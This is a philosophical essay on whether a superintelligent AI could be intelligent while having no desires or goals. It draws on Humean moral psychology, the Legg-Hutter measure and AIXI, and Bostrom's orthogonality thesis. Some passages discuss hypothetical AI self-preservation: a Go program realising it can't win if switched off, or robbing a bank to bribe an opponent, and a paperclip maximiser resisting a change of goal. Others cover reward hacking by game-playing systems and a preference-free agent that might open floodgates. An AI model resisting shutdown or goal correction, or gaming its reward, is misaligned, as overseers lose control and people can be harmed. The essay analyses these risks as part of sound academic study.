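Döring and Eker also hold that nobody desires what they think is already the case, since there would be nothing left to do about it. Atheist Ethicist points out that desires would then come and go strangely. A man who keeps his garden free of weeds would lose his desire each time he pulled up the last weed and regain it when the next one appeared. It is more natural to say that he wanted a tidy garden throughout and sometimes had no need to act on that desire.

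The other main response is that the Weather Watchers do have desires, but also have dispositions to act. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Similarly, a Weather Watcher would presumably start clearing the sky if it had limbs and knew how to use them to do so. So perhaps it already has a disposition to bring about sunshine, but its anatomy prevents it from acting on that disposition.

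Strawson replied that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise nearly everything would have nearly every disposition. Milligan gives the example of a pile of chemicals matching those in his own body. If organised in the right way, the pile would applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but nobody thinks the pile has a disposition to applaud. Giving the Weather Watcher limbs would give it a new disposition, whereas sugar is already disposed to dissolve before it is put in water.

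That leaves the Weather Watcher with, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition. According to Milligan, Smith (1998) considered the distinction between this and actually having the disposition a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, but Milligan thinks it is important. Gandhi would have tried to kill people if he had come to believe that killing them was desirable and that he had the chance, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a disposition to commit mass murder.

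Smith's side could fairly answer that a Weather Watcher differs from a pile of chemicals because it already hopes for sun, and this hope explains why it would use its new limbs to clear the clouds rather than gather them. But that answer seems to help Strawson. If the hope explains the disposition the creature would acquire, the hope existed before the disposition and can't be the same thing.

Strawson thinks that pleasure and displeasure make the Weather Watchers' states desires. Roughley agrees with him about action but uses the same method to argue that desire doesn't require pleasure or displeasure either. He imagines *Disaffected* Weather Watchers, who have lost the ability to enjoy or dislike anything. They still set standards for the weather, in effect thinking "let it be sunny", and still notice whether the weather meets them. Roughley considers this the core of wanting, though he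 admits that people might hesitate to use the everyday word for it. He thinks belief is the one ability they can't lose, because nothing can want something to be the case without some idea of what it is for things to be the case.

For Millikan, whether the Weather Watchers have desires seems to depend on their history. She holds that a desire has the function of helping to bring about its own fulfilment. It can fail to do so, and she explicitly allows for a desire that it rain tomorrow. But a desire must belong to a system that has sometimes succeeded. If the Weather Watchers descend from animals that could walk to sunnier places, their hopes could be desires that can no longer lead to action. If none of their ancestors ever acted, they would have no desires, even if they seemed to themselves to be hoping.

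### Idle or without desires

The Weather Watchers are the reverse of the amoeba. They have desires but no goals under the working definition, because they have no behaviour to organise. If they are possible, a completely idle mind can still want things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes desires that are affecting someone's mind now from *standing* desires, which are not. A man may want new skates for months while rarely thinking about them, and presumably he still wants them when he is asleep.

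This matters for Kaplan's superintelligence, which would sit waiting for input. Its waiting would be equally consistent with having no desires and with having desires that it couldn't act on, thought it useless to act on, or had already satisfied. Someone watching a person lie on a sofa couldn't tell which of these was true of that person either. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who no longer act unless prompted after a brain injury.

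Idleness is no evidence of hidden desires either. Atheist Ethicist compares desires to forces, which we have reason to believe in only when they help to explain something. A force that an equal and opposite force always cancels could exist, but we would have no reason to believe in it. If a machine's makers built it to wait, its design already explains why it waits. Claiming that it also wants something requires other evidence, such as what it does when it gets an opportunity. Roughley lists other usual effects of wanting. People notice information that bears on what they want, and their thoughts drift towards it, even when they do nothing. Researchers could in principle look for similar effects inside a machine, though only while it is running.

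### Beliefs and desires in machines

Philosophers who apply these ideas to AI mostly use definitions based on action, which don't require a system to feel anything. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* uses almost exactly Smith's definition and counts even a thermostat as having a desire. That desire is only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, not to keep the room comfortable. If the thermostat desired a comfortable room, it would be failing badly when it left the blinds open on a hot day.

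The same paper gives a similar account of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. AlphaZero wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches, because if it did, it would try to persuade people to play. The paper calls a desire *productive* if it can guide behaviour in many different situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce further desires. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, and so is a desire to make as many paper clips as possible, but AlphaZero's desire is not. On this account, AlphaZero is idle between games even though it has a desire, because the desire concerns only the board.

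The paper also uses direction of fit to argue that a machine can't learn new desires the way it can learn new beliefs. Looking out of the window can confirm that it is raining, but no observation can confirm a desire for rain. New desires must therefore come from old ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. This is plausible for a finished system that only updates its beliefs about the world. It has less bearing on systems still in training, because training is an outside influence that can change what a system pursues as well as what it represents.

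In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that a belief is any state that represents how the world is, and a desire is any state that represents an outcome to achieve or ranks possible outcomes. He argues that a system has free will if it is an agent with beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those states, and he does not list consciousness as a condition. He thinks that many AI systems are agents in this sense, and that some could have free will.

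Unlike *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, List doesn't extend this richer kind of agency to thermostats or simple chess computers. We can describe a chess computer as wanting to win, but describing it as a mechanism that turns each board position into the next explains its behavior just as well. Choice is worth attributing to a system only when doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. This is close to Dennett's test from Section 2, except that Dennett sometimes treats being an agent as simply being something that such explanations work for. List treats their success as evidence of something real in the system, as falling objects are evidence of gravity.

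Critics reply that a language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might help a model to predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units inside language models that tracked places and dates. This work supports the case for beliefs much more than the case for desires, though. A map of the world inside a model represents how things are, and finding one doesn't show that the model also represents how it wants things to be.

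Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, and List considers whether this counts against his view. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had argued that such machines don't act on their own, and that we should see them as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List answers that a system can be an agent while it is working even if it does nothing the rest of the time, and he compares it to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant. The comparison supports the idea that an inactive system needn't lack desires. But a hibernating animal eventually wakes up by itself, while a chatbot on standby becomes active only when someone writes to it.

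## Intelligence as a capacity and intelligence as success at goals

People call a sleeping mathematician intelligent because of the problems she could solve if she were awake. On this view, intelligence is a capacity, and a mind can have it without using it. On a rival view, intelligence is success at goals, so a system is intelligent to the extent that it achieves them. The two views rarely differ about people, since people who can solve problems usually have some they want to solve, but they differ sharply about the idle superintelligence, which could solve problems but has no goals.

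### Two kinds of definition

The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence in 1937 as the ability to solve new problems, which makes it a capacity. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball, which ties it to goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected many such definitions, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They thought this already covered abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning, because an agent that lacked them would achieve fewer goals.

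Many AI researchers define intelligence in a similar way. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence and finds that they treat it as something a system shows by acting. One, from Roli and colleagues in 2022, requires a truly general AI to identify and refine its own goals, which excludes the idle superintelligence. Molina (2026), in *What is an Intelligent System?*, explains that definitions based on goals are appealing partly because researchers can measure success from the outside, without a theory of how the mind works. But what counts as success varies with the task. Definitions that list abilities such as memory and reasoning have a different problem, because researchers don't agree on which abilities to include.

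Success in a single case is a poor guide to intelligence, as Legg and Hutter show with a game. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. A sensible player soon says yes every time, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Intelligence therefore involves choosing what is most likely to succeed, given what one knows.

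Money can also increase success at goals. *playing taboo with intelligence* describes a case in which Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. That person could now achieve far more goals but would be no smarter, so the essay proposes dividing success by the resources used. Legg and Hutter reject that approach, since a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their own measure puts every agent in the same set of environments, so the gift would not raise the person's score, because it changes the environment rather than the agent.

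Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition contains the word "ability", and an agent may be able to achieve goals that it never pursues. Read that way, the definition includes both the sleeping mathematician and the idle superintelligence. It excludes them only when Legg and Hutter turn it into a formula.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

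They use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands language. Psychologists face the same difficulty with animals. They can't explain a task to a rat, so they give it food when it does the right thing.

An agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that gives the probability of each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
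- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them all. A long random string has high complexity.
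- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment in a set called E. This contains all the environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The measure rewards breadth, so Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low.

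The weights are more controversial. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also admit that choosing a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say this makes a practical test hard to build.

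### An expert that never moves

A small example shows how the measure treats idleness. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, though real ones would be far more complex. In each, the agent has one chance to go left, go right or keep still, and earns a reward of 1 for the correct choice. Two agents know exactly how all three environments work and which one they are in, but one seeks reward and the other always keeps still.

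| Environment | Weight | Correct choice | Agent that seeks reward | Agent that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1/4 | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1/8 | Keep still | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The motionless expert gets the same score as a rock. An agent that chose at random would be right a third of the time and score about 0.29. Legg and Hutter rank random agents above only those that try to do badly. In this example, the motionless expert ranks below the random agent even though it isn't trying to do anything.

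Changing the weights would not help the expert much. If the third environment had a weight of 1/2 and the other two had weights of 1/4 and 1/8, the expert would score 0.5, but so would the rock, and the agent that seeks reward would still score 0.875.

A superintelligence that never acts is unintelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, but only because of how they defined intelligence. The two experts in the example have the same knowledge, and the formula counts only what they earn with it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective or any desire to use its intelligence. They set such agents aside because that intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

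Unlike the motionless expert, Kaplan's machine works when someone asks it to. The set E includes environments in which the agent reads a question in English and earns a reward for the right answer, and the machine would do well in those. But describing such an environment takes a long program, so these environments have tiny weights and would hardly affect the machine's score. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because they couldn't assume that a machine would understand language, but the idle superintelligence understands language perfectly and is indifferent to rewards.

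An examiner could easily fix this by explaining before each trial what earns the reward and asking the machine to get it. In the example, the machine's score would rise from 0.125 to 0.875 without any change in its knowledge. On the capacity view, the machine was equally intelligent both times, and the first test failed to reveal its intelligence.

An agent can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence without wanting anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A similar table could list the best action for every possible history in a huge range of environments. Legg and Hutter accept that a machine using this table would score very highly, and they don't see this as a problem, because they care about how well a system works rather than how it does so. The rewards in their formula come from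 the environment, so the formula measures success at goals set by the examiner rather than the agent.

### Prediction with and without reward

Legg and Hutter based their measure on AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier and that gets the highest possible score. AIXI extends *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. No computer could run either exactly, but comparing them shows what a predictor needs to become an agent that pursues a goal.

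Solomonoff induction predicts the next observation in a series. It uses every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. If the shortest program for this formula were 30 bits longer than the one for counting in twos, it would get about a billionth of the weight, so 58 would be possible but extremely unlikely.

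Let h be the history so far, and let P(h, μ) be the probability that environment μ would have produced the observations in it. The weight of μ is then:

w(μ, h) = 2^(−K(μ)) × P(h, μ)

The predictor calculates the probability of the next observation by averaging its probability under each environment, using the weights. The calculation doesn't include any measure of how good or bad an observation would be.

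AIXI uses the same weights but also has to choose an action. It considers every possible plan π and finds the one with the highest value of:

Σ w(μ, h) × V(π, μ, h)

Here V(π, μ, h) is the reward AIXI can expect from now on if it follows plan π in environment μ. AIXI takes the first step of the best plan, sees what happens and calculates again. The formula multiplies w, which comes from prediction, by V, which comes from reward. Before anything has happened, this sum is the same as the Legg-Hutter formula, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

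Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers and thinks there is an 80% chance that only the left one works and a 20% chance that only the right one does. If a working lever gives a reward of 1, pulling the left one has an expected reward of 0.8, against 0.2 for the right. But if the left lever gives only 0.1 when it works, its expected reward falls to 0.08, so the agent should pull the right one, even though its beliefs haven't changed. If neither lever gives any reward, the agent's beliefs give it no reason to prefer either.

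The mathematics therefore supports the conceptual claim from Section 1, at least for prediction, because it defines an ideal predictor without reference to goals. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test measures this kind of ability by asking people or machines to complete sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and rates each problem's difficulty by its complexity. A good predictor could do very well on it without seeking any reward, although something would still have to make it give its answers.

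Legg and Hutter object that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". The C-Test gives the solver all the data at the start, whereas an agent often has to act to find out what it needs to know. This limits Solomonoff induction as a model of intelligence, since a scientist who can choose which experiments to run will usually learn faster than one who can only read other people's results. The idle superintelligence does not have this limitation, because it can run experiments when asked.

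The predictor and the goals could also belong to different systems. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future and tells an obedient agent inside the universe how to achieve the agent's goal. Armstrong uses the pair to argue that great intelligence can serve almost any goal, but it also resembles Kaplan's machine and its user, because nearly all the intelligence is in the supercomputer while the goal belongs to the agent.

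AIXI consults expected reward every time it acts, but real AI systems needn't. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, and that the trained system can then perform without them. He argues that the standard model of a rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker and is "still too narrow" to describe intelligent systems in general. One of his counterexamples is a pool of AI services that together could do physics and design spacecraft without being much like a mind. A definition of intelligence that begins with an agent and its goals excludes such systems regardless of what they can do.

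### Whether arguments about AI risk switch definitions

An argument can go wrong if it uses "intelligence" in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the next. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for AI risk of this mistake. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
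2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is a short version of Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about *general* intelligence, the human kind but much more of it, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. They think the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which finds the best way to reach a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

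Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that thinks only about the Go board is like the soldier, and is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can think so far beyond the board could not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

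Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject that idea. It could also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. If winning at Go is its only final goal, and "matters more" means "does more for my goal", it would reject that idea too.

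Häggström thinks the same applies when a system reflects on whether to change its goals. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to make paperclips, and someone suggests that it protect ecosystems instead. It would judge the suggestion by which goal would lead to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep the one it had. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if it did.

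Häggström concludes that all intelligence can count as instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that everything intelligent has a goal. Every tool in a shed is useful for some job, even when nobody is doing one. Someone could agree with Häggström about what intelligence is for and still think that the idle superintelligence is intelligent.

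His argument about reflection also applies only to a mind that already has a final goal. The paperclip maker rejects new goals because it judges them by the goal it has. A mind with no goals would have no standard for judging new ones, so the argument doesn't show whether it would adopt a new goal or ignore it.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. If they were, an idle superintelligence would probably be impossible too, since a machine that knew it ought to prevent a disaster would act without waiting for a request. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, but they don't answer the question. They also ask whether such a machine would be an existential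 risk at all.

### Telling an idle intelligence from an inert object

Suppose Kaplan's machine and a brick are in separate sealed boxes, each with a slot for messages. Neither does anything, so watching the boxes won't show which is which. The obvious test is to post a hard problem through each slot and see what comes back.

This is a good test, but the problem needs to be new, because a box full of books might well contain the answer to an old one. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would be intelligent if intelligence were just the possession of knowledge. It would also help to try many kinds of problem. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make, so a single failure would prove little.

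The examiner must also avoid supplying the ability along with the problem. If the box contained a blank computer and the message included a complete program for finding the proof, the computer might return a proof without having been intelligent beforehand. Asking Kaplan's machine for a proof is more like putting sugar in water than giving limbs to one of the Weather Watchers from Section 3, because the request specifies what to find but not how to find it.

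Someone who defines intelligence as success at goals could object that the request gives the machine a goal, so the test shows only that the machine is intelligent while it has one, not that it was intelligent before. Nobody can watch the machine solve a problem without giving it a problem to solve. But a request of a dozen words can't contain the ability to prove a difficult theorem, so most of that ability must already have been in the machine. Otherwise the machine would go from having no intelligence to being superintelligent whenever a message arrived, and back again when it finished.

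In this test, a correct answer is strong evidence of intelligence, but silence is only weak evidence against it. A rat that ignores a maze may be unable to solve it or may not be hungry. Psychologists can offer the rat food, although Legg and Hutter note that this makes it hard to separate solving the task from working out what the task is. No reward or request would get the motionless expert to respond, so the test could not distinguish its box from the brick's.

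Opening the boxes might show whether they differ in intelligence. A brick contains nothing that could work out a proof. If the other box contained a computer that worked through each problem it received but never sent its answers, an engineer might be able to find the answers in its memory. Adding a printer would let the computer show its answers without making it any better at finding them. Legg and Hutter's claim that such intelligence would be unobservable is too strong, because it would be hidden only from someone limited to watching the slot.

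## The argument that intelligence needs no motivation

A computer that worked through problems in a sealed box might be intelligent and want nothing at all. The main argument that this is possible goes as follows:

1. Intelligence consists in forming accurate beliefs and finding means to ends.
2. Beliefs about facts and means do not by themselves produce desires.
3. So a mind could be intelligent without having any desires.

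*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" much as the first premise does, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Finding means requires ends, but the ends can be someone else's. A travel agent can find the cheapest way to Oslo without wanting to go there. Müller and Cannon would add to this definition the ability to question ends, but those ends could presumably be someone else's too.

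The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because beliefs might depend on desires even if they never produce them, just as leaves depend on roots they don't produce. Philosophers who follow David Hume fill this gap with a stronger claim, which *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories* sets out. They hold that states that represent the world and states that motivate are "distinct existences", with no necessary connection between them. If so, having an accurate belief doesn't require having a desire. Thinking might still need a motive to keep it going, but that would be a fact about how minds work, not about what beliefs are.

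### Hume and Smith on why beliefs don't motivate

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He divided reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other about causes and effects. A merchant uses the first kind when he adds up his accounts, but only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. As for the second kind, Hume thought that knowing what causes what can't move us to act if we are indifferent to both. For example, someone who learns that salt melts ice will salt the path only if they want the ice gone.

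Beliefs can still change what people want. In Hume's example, someone wants a fruit because they think it is delicious, and stops wanting it when they learn that it isn't. A new belief can also create a desire, as when someone with a headache hears that a plant relieves pain and starts to want it. But in both cases the person already wanted something else, pleasure or relief. The second premise says "by themselves" to allow for cases like these.

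People often seem to act on reason alone, without feeling any desire. Hume answered that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are calm, and that people mistake them for reason because they produce little emotion. His theory is hard to test because his followers can always say that a calm desire was at work.

Hume also thought that passions don't represent anything. He wrote that his being angry no more referred to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall did. That is hard to accept, because a desire for rain is plainly about rain. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) instead based the argument on direction of fit, the difference in how beliefs and desires respond to evidence. Seeing a dry street tends to end a belief that it is raining, but not a desire for rain. Smith argued that having a goal means being in a state that,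 like this desire, lasts and disposes its owner to change the world. He concluded that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire, because acting for a reason requires a goal.

Smith's account of the two states has exceptions. Sobel and Copp described a basketball fan who stops wanting her team to win as soon as it falls behind. Her desire gives way to contrary evidence, as a belief is supposed to. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Smith's paper raise a different worry. If anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then every action involves one by definition, and the theory is trivial. Within the year, Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments didn't settle the central issue in Hume's favour.

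Even if Smith is right, he has established only part of what the argument about intelligence needs. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu divides the Humean theory into two claims. The first is that nobody acts without a desire, and the second is that reasoning can produce a new desire only by starting from an existing one. If only the first were true, a mind would need a desire to act but might acquire one just by thinking, and a mind that thought well enough might always acquire one. If the second is also true, a mind that began with no desires could reason forever without gaining any. Something other than reasoning, such as further training or damage, might still give it one.

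Sinhababu notes that his version is stronger than the one in Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In that book, Smith allows that a rational person may come to want to do something because they have come to believe they have good reason to do it. Smith, one of the best-known defenders of Hume, therefore doesn't fully accept the second premise.

### Nagel's challenge

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a belief can motivate without an earlier desire. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, quotes an example that Philippa Foot used in support of Nagel. A man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He isn't hungry now, so hunger can't be his motive. A Humean will say that the man wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow.

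Nagel agreed that the man has this desire but denied that it needs to have caused anything. If the thought of tomorrow's hunger gets him to go shopping, it follows that he wants to avoid being hungry. Saying that he wants this may just be another way of saying that the thought moved him.

Pigden answers with an analogy. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, but they are separate people who had to do something to bring him into existence, not just another way of describing him. Similarly, a desire can be a real cause of an action even if the action guarantees that there was a desire.

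Pigden also thinks that wanting something involves being ready to take any available route to it and to remove whatever is in the way. Someone who really wants to whistle, for example, will take out their chewing gum first. If Foot's shopper wants to avoid hunger, he should also be glad of an invitation to dinner tomorrow. A man moved only by the thought about shopping might buy food but see no point in the invitation. Pigden accepts that such a man is conceivable, but thinks he would be psychologically weird. Most shoppers would welcome the invitation, which suggests that they do want to avoid hunger.

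Nagel's supporters could accept all this and still ask where the desire came from, just as we could ask where John's parents came from. Perhaps the man wants to avoid hunger tomorrow because he recognises that the hungry person will be him. Pigden's parallel doesn't rule this out. It shows only that Nagel hasn't proved his claim.

A better reason to doubt it is that someone could apparently recognise the same fact and not care. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt and that he will feel it, but he would still choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. If recognising a reason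 always produced a desire, the man would have to be missing some fact about Tuesdays, and it's hard to say what that fact would be.

### McDowell's kind person

John McDowell endorsed Nagel's argument in 1978 and applied it to morality. He thinks that when a kind person comes across someone in trouble, they see that the situation calls for help, and seeing this is enough to move them to act. Someone who walks past hasn't seen the situation in the same way. On this view, a kind person's state of mind can't be divided into neutral knowledge of the facts and a separate desire to help. David Bakhurst's *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends McDowell's view that moral reasons don't depend on desires.

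Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, argues that kindness is very similar to hunger, a likeness McDowell found highly implausible. Sinhababu compares a hungry person looking at strawberries with a kind person looking at a pedestrian who has broken a leg. The hungry person thinks about how to pay, the kind person thinks about how to call an ambulance, and both ignore the birdsong. Both get annoyed by obstacles such as a slow queue or a phone with no signal. Vivid sensations, such as the redness of the strawberries or the sound of the pedestrian moaning, strengthen the hunger and the kindness. People who are full or callous don't react in these ways.

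Sinhababu adds that McDowell needs desire to explain hunger anyway, so explaining kindness the same way is simpler. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because similar effects can have different causes. Still, McDowell would need to point to something about kindness that desire can't explain, and the comparison with hunger makes that difficult.

If McDowell is right after all, an idle superintelligence would lack some knowledge, because seeing an injured person's situation as a kind person does would move it to help. But it could still know that the person's leg was broken, how to set it and what a kind person would do next. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might be perfect at finding means to ends but lack some other ability it would need to understand moral facts fully.

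Some philosophers hold a related view, that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view and 45% accepted or leaned towards the opposite one. He considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Supporters of the first view usually allow that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a superintelligence that felt no moral motivation, and it would be just as capable.

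### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim that intelligence and motivation are independent. He asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent. He claims that more or less any of these agents could exist in principle. An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to calculate digits of pi, could be slow-witted or superintelligent.

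Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways:

- A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.
- To have a goal at all, an agent may need to connect it to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
- An intelligent mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
- The thesis concerns what is logically possible. Giving a superintelligence a particular goal could still be very hard in practice.

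The thesis gets some support from Hume, but Bostrom doesn't think it depends on him. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

The first of these defences doesn't work for an idle mind. If knowing that people are suffering produced even a slight motive to help them, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips badly enough would still make paperclips, but one with no desires would start to help, because it would have no desire to outweigh that motive. Nagel's and McDowell's objections are therefore a bigger problem for the idle superintelligence than for Bostrom's thesis.

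The thesis also concerns which goals an intelligent agent can have, and every agent on Bostrom's graph has one, so it doesn't show that an intelligent agent could have no goal. Similarly, a parcel of any colour can have more or less any weight, but it must weigh something. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry writes that two equally smart entities could have totally different aims, "or none at all", and might sit there doing nothing. Bostrom's thesis supports the claim that their aims could differ, but not that they could have no aims or do nothing.

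Dung's evidence for the thesis has the same limit. He points out that developers can train AI systems to score highly on almost any reward function, which is the rule that determines what earns a reward. Some video game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that happened to collect points. This is good evidence that skill can serve a pointless goal. But every system trained this way has a reward function, so the evidence includes no case without one.

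Dung mentions a possible exception. Patrick Butlin has argued that systems trained purely by supervised learning, in which they learn to reproduce correct answers from examples, can't have goals. If that is right, and if such a system could become highly intelligent, it would be a case of intelligence without goals. The argument for this would depend on how such systems work, not on the orthogonality thesis.

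### An agent that values every outcome equally

In decision theory, the obvious way to represent an agent with no goals is to give every outcome the same utility. Suppose an agent gives every outcome a utility of 5. It controls a laboratory and a dam, and it can keep still, work on a vaccine or open the floodgates. The expected utility of an action *a* is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. If working on the vaccine has a 90% chance of success, its expected utility is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Keeping still and opening the floodgates also have an expected utility of 5. The probabilities for any action add up to 1, so the result is always 5, whatever the agent knows about the consequences. If every outcome had a utility of 0 or 1,000 instead of 5, all the actions would still be tied.

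This agent might know exactly how many people the flood would drown, but its utility function still gives it no reason to open the floodgates or leave them shut. The usual rule is to choose an action that no other action beats. Here any of the three qualifies, so the agent won't necessarily keep still.

The agent's behavior then depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses at random each time, it will keep still about a third of the time, and the chance that it keeps still ten times in a row is 1 in 59,049. If it always takes the first action on its list, an engineer could make it idle forever by putting "keep still" at the top, but the order of the list would then explain its idleness, rather than its lack of preferences.

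An agent that chose each small step at random would be unlikely to develop a vaccine, because that takes many correct steps in a row. It would be more likely to open a dam's floodgates, since that might take only one step. Having no preferences therefore wouldn't make a powerful machine safe.

Having a very weak preference is also different from having none, because in standard decision theory even a tiny preference determines everything the agent does if no other preference opposes it. Suppose the agent gives outcomes with a vaccine a utility of 5.001 and everything else 5. If working on the vaccine is the only action that can produce one, that action has an expected utility of 5.0009, while the other two stay at 5. The agent will work on the vaccine every time, just as it would if a vaccine had a utility of a million.

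It is debatable whether a rational mind could regard all outcomes as equal. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that Hume's supporters and opponents should both accept that a rational person desires things to the extent that they expect them to be good. An agent that was rational in this sense and valued everything equally would have to think that a vaccine was no better than a flood. Someone who believes in objective goodness would say the agent was mistaken. A Humean could reply that what is good from an agent's point of view depends on what the agent cares about, so an agent that cared about nothing would not be mistaken.

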